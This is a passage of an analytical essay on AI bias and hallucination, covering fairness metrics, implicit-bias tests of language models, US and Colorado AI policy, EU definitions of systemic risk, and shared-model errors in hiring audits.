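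A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a reliable borrower in Group A is four times as likely as one in Group B to be flagged by mistake. The bank could change the model so that both groups had false positive and false negative rates of 20%. In Group B it would then flag 160 defaulters and 160 reliable borrowers, so a flag would be right only half the time, compared with 80% of the time in Group A. As long as the base rates differ and the model flags some reliable borrowers by mistake, the bank can't make all three measures equal across the groups.

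The base rates may themselves be wrong. Arrest records depend partly on where the police patrol, so a group's recorded reoffending rate can exceed its real one. Meding cites a distinction between biased training data and unequal ground truth, which is a real difference between the groups. The formula works the same way for both. Banks have the further problem that they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

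### Choosing the measure by the decision

When bias metrics are incompatible, the choice between them should depend on how the model is used. If the bank refuses a loan to everyone the model flags, the people it wrongs are reliable borrowers, so the false positive rate is the natural measure to compare. If a charity uses the same model to offer free debt advice to the people flagged, the worst mistake is to miss somebody who needs help, so it should compare false negative rates. An analyst who uses the flags to forecast losses needs them to be equally reliable in each group, and the PPV measures that reliability.

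This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the mathematics that fairness is meaningless, but it works less well when several people have a stake in one decision. The borrower cares most about mistaken refusals and the bank about bad loans, and no formula can determine which mistake matters more. A company that chooses a metric after seeing its results can also pick one that makes its product look fair, which Meding calls fairness hacking. A rule could prevent this by specifying the metric before the test.

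Discrimination law leaves more room for judgement than a metric does. In an EU case about indirect discrimination, an employer can still justify a rule that caused a gap between groups. A court may accept a typing test for typists even if one group does worse on it. A fixed limit on the gap would forbid some practices that the law permits. A tool with equal group averages could also meet the limit while treating one person worse because of her sex.

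Choosing a metric to suit the decision also requires knowing what the decision will be. A language model may write a recipe in one conversation and compare job applicants in the next, so its developer cannot test every use in advance. Some researchers whom Meding cites conclude that such models cannot be fair at all. A more modest approach is to test for general tendencies that might affect many decisions.

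### Models that pass explicit tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source Llama family. They first gave GPT-4 three existing bias tests and found little or no bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

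Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect stereotypes that people may hold but would not admit to. The human version measures reaction times. For language models, the researchers supplied two names or group labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, and asked the model to write one of the two names after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women, plus the share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men, minus 1. A score of 0 means the pairings don't lean toward the stereotype, and a score of 1 means they all fit it. In one reply, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant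 words with "black", for a score of 1.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to two roles. For example, it had to decide whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on management while the other led one on weddings. Across many such choices, an unbiased model would follow the stereotype half the time. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, and it more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary job and the white candidate for an executive job.

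Bai and colleagues used about 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average across the models, the word-association test and the decision test each found a statistically significant tilt for 19 of the 21. With so many prompts, even a slight tilt can be significant, so this count shows how widespread the tilts were but is a poor guide to their size. The tilt was weaker in decisions than in word associations. It did not always go against the disadvantaged group, since both tests showed a tilt in favour of gay people.

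In a further experiment, GPT-4 did the word association and decision tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, which would raise an even chance to about 73%. But the word list was still in the prompt when GPT-4 made the decision, so it may have influenced the choice directly. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the decisions to match the word lists, which limits what the result can show about real use. The only two stereotypes without a significant tilt in the word test concerned Asian and Hispanic names, but the decision test found a tilt for both, so a developer who relied on word associations alone would have missed them.

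When Bai and colleagues described one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4's answers were much less biased, though still not perfectly even. It approved of a female student studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. The CV tool in the hiring case scores candidates one at a time, which resembles this version more than the forced choice between Julia and Ben. A recruiter's request is closer to the forced choice if it gives a chatbot two CVs and asks which person suits which job. Real CVs also contain qualifications, which the short profiles mostly lacked.

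The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can pass an explicit bias test and still be biased, but weak evidence of how many applicants would lose a job. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments did not test the products of late 2026. Bai and colleagues recommend using the word test as a first indicator of where to look further.

Training a model to avoid offensive answers may itself contribute to implicit bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that such training increased implicit bias in models' outputs. They attribute this to a kind of colour-blindness. When "black" and "white" could refer to either colours or people, the trained models represented race less strongly in their internal activity, so the safeguards against racist answers probably weren't triggered. Bai co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent confirmation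 of the earlier result. If the explanation is right, a developer could reduce this bias by making a model represent race more clearly, but some politicians would regard that as bias too.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order about the language models that the US government buys. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology that can distort AI output. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. This matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini, which temporarily stopped generating images of people in February 2024 after widespread complaints. The order says another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but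 made them for other races.

These are fair examples of bias. A picture of a Viking with the wrong ancestry is inaccurate, and a refusal that depends on race is unequal treatment. But the order's description of DEI also covers the "incorporation" into models of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Bai and colleagues built their tests on research into unconscious bias, European lawyers use intersectionality to describe discrimination against older women, and systemic racism is close to what NIST calls systemic bias. So the order classifies as ideology some concepts that others use to find bias.

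The order lets agencies buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, so it covers hallucination as well as bias. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle partly through disclosure, for example by publishing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The order applies only to government purchases and expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market.

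The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", so on its face it applies to dogmas of both the left and the right. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests that compare responses to paired political prompts, such as requests for a speech on each side of a debate. They can also ask what a vendor changed to comply with foreign regulation, which could include the AI Act. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency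 can end the contract and charge it the cost of removing the model.

The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) added the requirements to its purchasing policy in May. The guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It sets no minimum score for models, so each agency has to judge whether a model is neutral enough.

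Critics disagree about whether the policy goes too far or not far enough. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argued soon after the order that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies would have to match the government's idea of truth to win contracts. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of neutral government systems but considers the controls weak, because vendors test their own models and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She doubts the government's commitment because it kept expanding its use of xAI's model Grok, which had generated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated talking points of Holocaust deniers. She also objects that complaints go to the vendor, although the guidance requires agencies to create a process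 for their own staff to report violations.

The government has a reasonable case for setting terms as a customer. A tax office should not buy a chatbot that gives partisan answers, and most people would agree whichever party was in power. But the order names only one ideology and lets officials who answer to the president decide what is neutral. Publishing a set of test questions and having an independent body mark the answers would address much of this problem.

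### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado took nearly the opposite approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent it in decisions such as hiring and lending. The definition excluded using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

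Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026, before it was due to take effect. Fox News reported that xAI's lawyers argued the law would force developers to produce "progressive ideology" and separated the discrimination Colorado favours from the discrimination it disfavours. Two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups and by exempting some discrimination intended to advance diversity.

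If the base rates differ, the bank will usually need a different cut-off score for each group to give reliable borrowers in both the same risk of a mistaken refusal. The side that looks at outcomes would see this as correcting a bias, while the side that looks at how the bank treats each applicant would see it as introducing one, because two people with the same score can get different answers because of their group.

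American courts faced this conflict long before AI. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city feared a disparate impact claim, but the court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Justice Department could therefore point to a real danger in telling companies to remove every difference between groups.

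But Colorado's law did not require that. Its definition covered only unlawful differences, and a vendor can reduce a disparity without treating anybody according to their group. It might find that its CV tool penalises career gaps, that gaps do not predict performance, and that removing them from the score helps women. Every applicant then faces the same rule, and the ranking probably improves. The vendor would have to compare results for men and women to discover the problem, but that comparison does not impose a quota. The law's exemption for diversity programmes was harder to defend, because a programme's purpose could excuse conduct that might otherwise have counted as discrimination.

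Colorado's legislators replaced the law in May 2026, before a court could settle the argument. The lawsuit was only one reason, as lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since 2024. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, said the law had driven some technology businesses away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general said he would not enforce the old law while its replacement was pending.

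The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that it drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" and the general duty to prevent it, and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws. Companies must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job or loan. After an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide where "commercially reasonable". If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it will divide the blame between the tool's developer and the company that used it, and a contract cannot shift either one's share to the other.

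A rejected applicant in Colorado will therefore know more than she does now, but the new law does not require anyone to compare results across groups. She could receive a full explanation of her own rejection and still not know that the tool ranks most women low. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature has budgeted for less than half of one full-time post to do so.

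## What makes a risk systemic

A hiring tool that ranks most women low can harm many people without creating a systemic risk. Economists developed the concept of systemic risk to explain how one bank's failure can bring down others. EU lawmakers have since applied the term to online platforms and AI models, defining it differently each time, and researchers who classify the dangers of AI also disagree about what it means. Whether hallucination and bias qualify as systemic risks depends partly on which definition applies.

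### From bank failures to a legal term

In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. One of the most cited definitions of systemic risk draws on this history. In 2003 George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott defined it as the risk that a whole system will break down, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites this definition, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes a further clause, in which Kaufman and Scott give correlations among most or all of the parts as the evidence of such a breakdown. In 2008 the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz defined systemic risk as the probability that one event will start "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets".

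These definitions emphasise different mechanisms. In Schwarcz's chain, each loss causes the next. Kaufman and Scott's correlations can also arise without a chain, for example if many banks own the same bad investment and lose money on the same day. In AI, a biased model that many employers use resembles the shared investment, and a false statement that one website copies from another resembles the chain.

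The EU wrote the concept of systemic risk into law after the financial crisis of 2008. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the stability of the financial system. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system which could seriously harm both the real economy and the functioning of the EU's internal market. Since a 2019 amendment, damage to the economy of a single member state can be enough. The disruption must threaten harm outside the financial system, so a bank's losses do not meet the definition, however large they are, if firms can still borrow and pay their staff.

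### Systemic, systematic, widespread and catastrophic

Suppose ten banks each have €40 million of capital to absorb losses. Bank 2 has lent €50 million to Bank 1, Bank 3 has lent €50 million to Bank 2, and so on. If Bank 1 fails and repays nothing, Bank 2 loses more than its capital and fails too, then Bank 3, and eventually all ten. The risk is systemic because one bank's failure can bring down the others. If each bank had €60 million of capital instead, Bank 2 would survive with €10 million and no other bank would fail. Bank 1's failure is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell whether the risk was systemic by looking at Bank 1 alone.

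"Systemic" does not mean systematic, widespread or catastrophic. An error is systematic if it recurs in the same direction, as when Bank 4's software undervalues its loans by 2% every month. Harm is widespread if it reaches many people or firms, as when all ten banks lose a little to card fraud every week but none of them fails. An event is catastrophic if the damage is extreme, as when Bank 1 collapses and its customers lose their life savings, even if the other nine banks carry on as usual.

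To show that bias or hallucination would stop a labour market or a court system from working properly, one would have to identify how the failure spreads through that system, as bank failures spread through loans between banks. It is not enough that bias in the statistical sense is systematic by definition, or that a popular chatbot can make hallucination widespread.

### The EU's two digital definitions

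The concept of systemic risk had spread beyond finance long before chatbots. According to Carey, a 2003 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applied it to risks that affect health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The EU's digital laws widened it further, and neither requires a whole system to break down for a risk to count as systemic.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lists systemic risks without defining the term. Under Article 34(1), as Hacker and colleagues describe it, very large platforms and search engines must assess four categories:

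- the spread of illegal content
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The list is open, so a platform may have to assess other risks as well.

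The AI Act does define systemic risk, in Article 3(65), which Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote in full. A risk must meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact must result either from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole.
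- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other firms build with it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, left this definition unchanged.

The word "specific" causes the most difficulty. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings. On the strictest, a risk would count only if weaker models did not pose it at all. This would exclude help with cyberattacks, for example, because older models can help attackers too. On the loosest, a risk would count if the most advanced models have the relevant ability, even if many others share it. The middle reading requires the risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the structure of the Act and the Commission's guidelines support the middle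 reading. A risk that is high but roughly equal in old and new models would then not be systemic, which makes it harder to classify any failure that older models share as a systemic risk.

Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, a model can also drop out of the top group when a better one appears, even if the older model has the same users and poses the same dangers as before. Hacker and colleagues call this the moving target problem. They argue that the Act confuses the question of which risks are systemic with the question of which companies should have extra duties. Exempting small firms from paperwork might be sensible, but it would not make their models safe.

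The market condition is also odd, because if "Union market" refers only to commerce, a violation of people's dignity counts only once it has economic effects. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the legal framework that makes up the market, though they admit the wording is not conclusive. The DSA rests on the same treaty article as the AI Act and has no such condition, so the EU could have left it out of the AI Act without exceeding its legal powers.

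The DSA mainly covers content that spreads among a platform's users, while the AI Act mainly covers flaws that spread from a model into other companies' products. Recital 110 of the AI Act includes the kind of chain reaction familiar from banking, but only as one example in a long list, alongside cyberattacks, disinformation and harmful bias.

### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues propose a broader test in a paper they presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026. They draw its four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and research on complex systems.

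Scale is the share of a system that the harm reaches. Collective harm is damage beyond the sum of individual losses, such as a general loss of trust in courts. Irreversibility means fixing the fault later would not undo the damage. Complexity means connections let a failure spread in ways that are hard to predict or contain.

They also distinguish four levels at which a systemic risk can arise.

| Level | How the failure spreads | Example |
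|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model | A leading model's bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Financial firms' models react alike and make a market more volatile |
| Model and platform | A platform amplifies what a model produces | Grok's sexual images spread on X |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into its decisions | Predictive policing repeats the bias in old police records |

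The levels help an investigator decide what to test. Testing one model could reveal a single-model risk, but it would miss a failure that occurs only when several companies' models react to the same event.

Hacker and colleagues apply the criteria to both failures. They suggest that even an accusation as serious as the one in Holmen's case may not be a systemic risk if such cases remain exceptional. They argue that hallucinations become systemic when they are common enough to weaken trust in sources of information, including evidence in court, and to degrade democratic debate. Similarly, one biased output is not a systemic risk, but a model that repeats the bias across millions of interactions can shut a group out of jobs, housing and credit, and a later software update will not make up for the years its members lost. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is clearly a systemic risk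 and that hallucinations generally are too.

The criteria are more convincing than these conclusions. Hacker and colleagues set no threshold for any criterion and do not say whether a risk must meet all four. They also give no figures for how far trust in courts has fallen or how many applicants a shared model has excluded, so they show how the two failures could become systemic but not that either has.

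Complexity is the hardest criterion to establish for hallucination. Hacker and colleagues argue partly that language models are too complex for anyone to guarantee their accuracy. But unpredictability in one part of a system doesn't show that failure spreads to other parts. Bank 1 might collapse without warning, and the damage would still end at Bank 2 if Bank 2 had enough capital. Their other argument, that false information influences later decisions, is more relevant because researchers could trace that connection.

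### Is "systemic" a word for uncertainty?

Carey objects altogether to the AI Act's use of the term "systemic risk". He argues that it stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the Commission proposed the Act, and legislators added rules for such models late in the negotiations. They expected serious harms but could not agree on how these would arise. Financial regulators can study past crises, such as that of 2008, and look for weaknesses within the financial system. Carey describes the systemic risks of AI as speculative and diffuse, because many depend on how models interact with the rest of society.

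Carey identifies three consequences. The law turns scientific uncertainty into legal uncertainty, because companies cannot tell in advance what "systemic risk" covers. It lets the companies that build the models largely decide what counts as a systemic risk. It also attaches the label to models, although harm usually occurs in the systems that firms build with them. Carey objects to this concept but still considers regulation of general-purpose AI essential.

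Other critics cited by Hacker and colleagues raise related concerns. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each identify systemic risks by legitimate methods but reach incompatible answers, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between them. Palumbo worries that a vague term weakens democratic control by letting whoever interprets it make political choices.

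The main reply is that a flexible term suits a technology that changes faster than legislation. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and adjust the technical thresholds without a new law. Legislators adopted the DSA's open list, for example, in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could still use it in 2026 to investigate Grok. A closed list of the dangers known in 2022 might well have left out AI tools that generate images inside a social network.

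Uncertainty is also a normal part of the concept outside finance. Carey himself reports that researchers commonly give systemic risk four characteristics: complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity, and ripple effects beyond the source. By that account, legislators were right to associate the term with uncertainty. They would have been wrong only if they had treated uncertainty as sufficient and ignored the ripple effects, but the AI Act requires that a risk be able to spread along the value chain.

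The contrast with finance is also weaker than critics suggest. The EU's financial definition of systemic risk gives no figure for how serious the consequences must be, although Hacker and colleagues credit financial regulation with precise technical definitions. More of the precision comes from a common set of indicators, called a risk dashboard, which the EU requires the Systemic Risk Board to help develop for identifying and measuring systemic risk. The board's findings lead to warnings and recommendations, whereas the AI Act ties the term to binding duties, and a company that ignores them can be fined 3% of turnover. A vague definition is easier to accept when the result is a warning than when it is a fine. Carey's objection therefore supports publishing indicators more than it supports abandoning the term.

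Much of the uncertainty about hallucination and bias lies in estimating when a model's failures become systemic harm. Testers can measure how often a model invents an answer or favours one group, even if they disagree about the best measure. But there is no agreed way to estimate how many invented citations would make a court system's judgments less reliable, or how many employers can share a biased tool before the people it rejects have nowhere else to apply. Indicators for those two quantities would be more useful to a regulator than another general definition.

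### Where researchers place the two failures

Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief published before the AI Act became law, divided the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. They placed both bias and hallucination under unreliability, treating bias as discrimination and hallucination as a form of misinformation. The risks they called systemic were the concentration of economic power, the spread of one set of values, and disruption from adopting AI faster than society can adapt. These would remain even if every model were completely reliable.

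Maham and Küspert divided the subject clearly but acknowledged that their categories overlap. They noted that bias in training data could worsen economic inequality, a risk they classed as systemic. They also warned that a flaw in one model could affect thousands of applications, which is close to what Hacker and colleagues call a single-model systemic risk.

Uuk and colleagues classified the risks differently in 2024. They searched academic databases, found 1,781 documents and used 86 of them to compile 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of those risks. Large-scale discrimination is one of the categories, but hallucination is not. The closest category is "information", which covers large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things. Biased training data and a model's inability to generate accurate information are both listed as sources.

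The list of systemic risks compiled by Uuk and colleagues is good evidence of what academics had written about, but weak evidence of which dangers are real. They did not judge whether any risk was plausible, and they based this first version on a rapid reading of the documents. They adopted the AI Act's definition, which they took to mean large-scale risks to society, and searched for phrases such as "societal harm" and "existential risk", so their search assumed a broad category from the start.

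The international reports on AI safety, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, have treated bias differently from one edition to the next. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that biases in a dominant model could spread through many sectors, and discussed this under market concentration and single points of failure. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave bias its own section among malfunctions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists the other malfunctions as reliability problems and loss of control. Single points of failure remained among the systemic risks, so the full report covered bias and one way it could spread in different chapters.

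*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left bias out for that reason, so the omission implies nothing about whether bias can be systemic. The report classifies hallucination as a malfunction, under reliability. Its two systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A footnote explains that "systemic" here refers to risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI, and that the AI Act uses the term differently.

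| Source | Hallucination | Bias | What "systemic" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maham and Küspert | Unreliability | Unreliability | Risks from centralised development and rapid adoption |
| Uuk and colleagues | Source of systemic risk | Systemic risk if large-scale; biased data a source | Large-scale threats to societies or economies |
| Hacker and colleagues | Systemic if it damages trust in information at scale | Systemic if large-scale | Risks judged by scale, collective harm, irreversibility and complexity |
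| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Outside the scope | Risks from widespread deployment |

Some of the same people worked on several of these lists. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote the papers by Hacker and colleagues and by Uuk and colleagues, and belonged to the writing group of the 2026 safety report. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of that report, was also one of Uuk's co-authors. This overlap suggests that the lists differ more because of their purposes than because of rival views of the evidence. An invented fact appears as a malfunction in a list organised by causes and as damage to public knowledge in a list organised by consequences.

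The 2026 report even divides a single chain of events between its categories. It classifies hallucination, such as citing non-existent precedents in legal briefs, as a malfunction, but it discusses automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, under systemic risks. A regulator who copied these headings into law would have separate rules for a chatbot's invention of a precedent and a lawyer's trust in it. The report also treats correlated failures among AI agents built on the same model as a reliability problem, although Hacker and colleagues would treat them as a possible systemic risk.

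## When many decisions share the same biased model

Researchers who class bias as a systemic risk often have one situation in mind: many organisations making decisions with the same model. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. The argument that it is dangerous has four premises:

1. Many decision-makers use the same model or similar ones.
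2. Those models make mistakes about the same people.
3. Mistakes that fall on the same people do harm that scattered mistakes would not.
4. Audits, complaints and discrimination law mostly miss that harm.

There is good evidence that models share mistakes. It is much less clear that shared mistakes leave more people without work.

### Five employers and one model

Suppose a qualified woman applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of applicants like her. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model that always gives her the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 such applicants.

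| Wrong rejections per applicant | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 people | 90,000 people |
| One to four | 40,950 people | 0 people |
| All five | 1 person | 10,000 people |
| Total wrong rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Each employer wrongly rejects 10,000 people in both cases, so an auditor who examined only one employer could not tell the cases apart. The shared model is also better for many applicants, because 90,000 are never wrongly rejected, compared with 59,049 when errors are independent.

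Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this pattern outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get the bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people who get the bad result everywhere by the share expected if errors were independent. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and the five employers with one model score 10,000. The calculation is the same whether the model rejects people for their age or for the font on their CV, so homogenization is not itself a form of bias or discrimination.

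### How much employers share

A few vendors supply much of the market for hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023 one vendor, HireVue, supplied algorithms to more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, and to eight of the ten largest federal agencies. But companies that use the same vendor don't necessarily use the same model. At another vendor, pymetrics, only 42 of 555 models served more than one company, and very few people applied to two companies through the same model.

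Employers can also adapt a shared model to their own needs, which may make them less likely to share its errors. In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues adapted one general-purpose model to several tasks. Training only a small classifier on top of the unchanged model produced more homogenization than adjusting the whole model. The objection is therefore stronger for employers who retrain a model thoroughly than for those who barely change it.

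Avoiding a shared model did not always reduce the overlap in failures. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same pictures even more often than models built from a shared one, perhaps because they had all learned from the same narrow collection. In separate experiments on credit and census data, sharing training data generally increased the overlap.

### Mistakes that coincide

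Even models that companies develop separately make overlapping errors. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial systems on 11 sets of text, images and speech. On one set of recordings, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improving one system rarely helped the people whom all of them failed. Across the 11 sets, failures shared by every system made up 27% of the errors that an improving system could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix.

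Language models show the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at four-option questions that two models had both answered wrong. Across 71 models, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, buying from a rival vendor gives less protection than it once did.

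Part of the overlap arises because some cases, such as noisy recordings or questions with tempting wrong answers, would be hard for people too. When Toups and colleagues tested diagnoses of skin disease, dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same cases even more than the models did. But only the models' results overlapped more on darker skin than on lighter skin.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants using online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. It trained each client's model on the game results of at least 50 of that client's employees, so its records are a good test of whether adapting models to each employer makes their decisions independent. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models recommended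 against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection without human review.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions received four negative recommendations, compared with about 3% expected from four independent decisions at the average rate. Of people who applied to ten positions, 4% received ten negative recommendations. Training on each client's own staff therefore did not make the decisions independent, probably in part because pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days.

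For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to no more often than independent decisions would predict, which suggests that the overlap may be peculiar to screening by a single vendor. But the economists designed their applicants to be about equally attractive, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged ability well would reject some of the same people even without shared software. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot say how many of the rejections were mistakes.

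### Audits of CV screening

Shared mistakes are shared bias only if the models disfavor the same groups. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to offer each applicant a first phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. In the economists' experiment with real firms, the gap was 1.6 points.

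Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names over white names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Models from rival companies therefore came to lean the same way, but in the opposite direction to the one most critics had feared. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the change, but did not test this.

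These results also support the objection that a shared model may be less biased than the people it replaces. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. If that result held in real hiring, a firm that used this model instead of recruiters for its first screening would probably treat Black and white names more equally than the average firm in the economists' experiment.

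Other audits differ on the direction of the bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. The versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Both audits included a DeepSeek model, though not necessarily the same version. DeepSeek approved women more often in the first audit but estimated lower salaries for them in the second.

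A model's bias can also depend on how an employer sets up the request. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias linked to names in four models, but when they asked a model to choose between two CVs, the order of the CVs affected its choice. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the job produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions against bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that higher scores for women are widespread, but that which gender scores higher may depend on the wording of the job advertisement.

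Two employers that use the same model may not share its bias, for example if one asks it for a yes or no and the other asks it for a salary. Proof that they bought the same product is therefore not enough to show that they discriminate against the same people.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether different models reject the same person. The researchers generated 760 pairs of applicants for 76 graduate occupations, then varied the race, sex and age of one applicant in each pair. Ten models from different companies chose whom to interview, 20 times for each version of a pair. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

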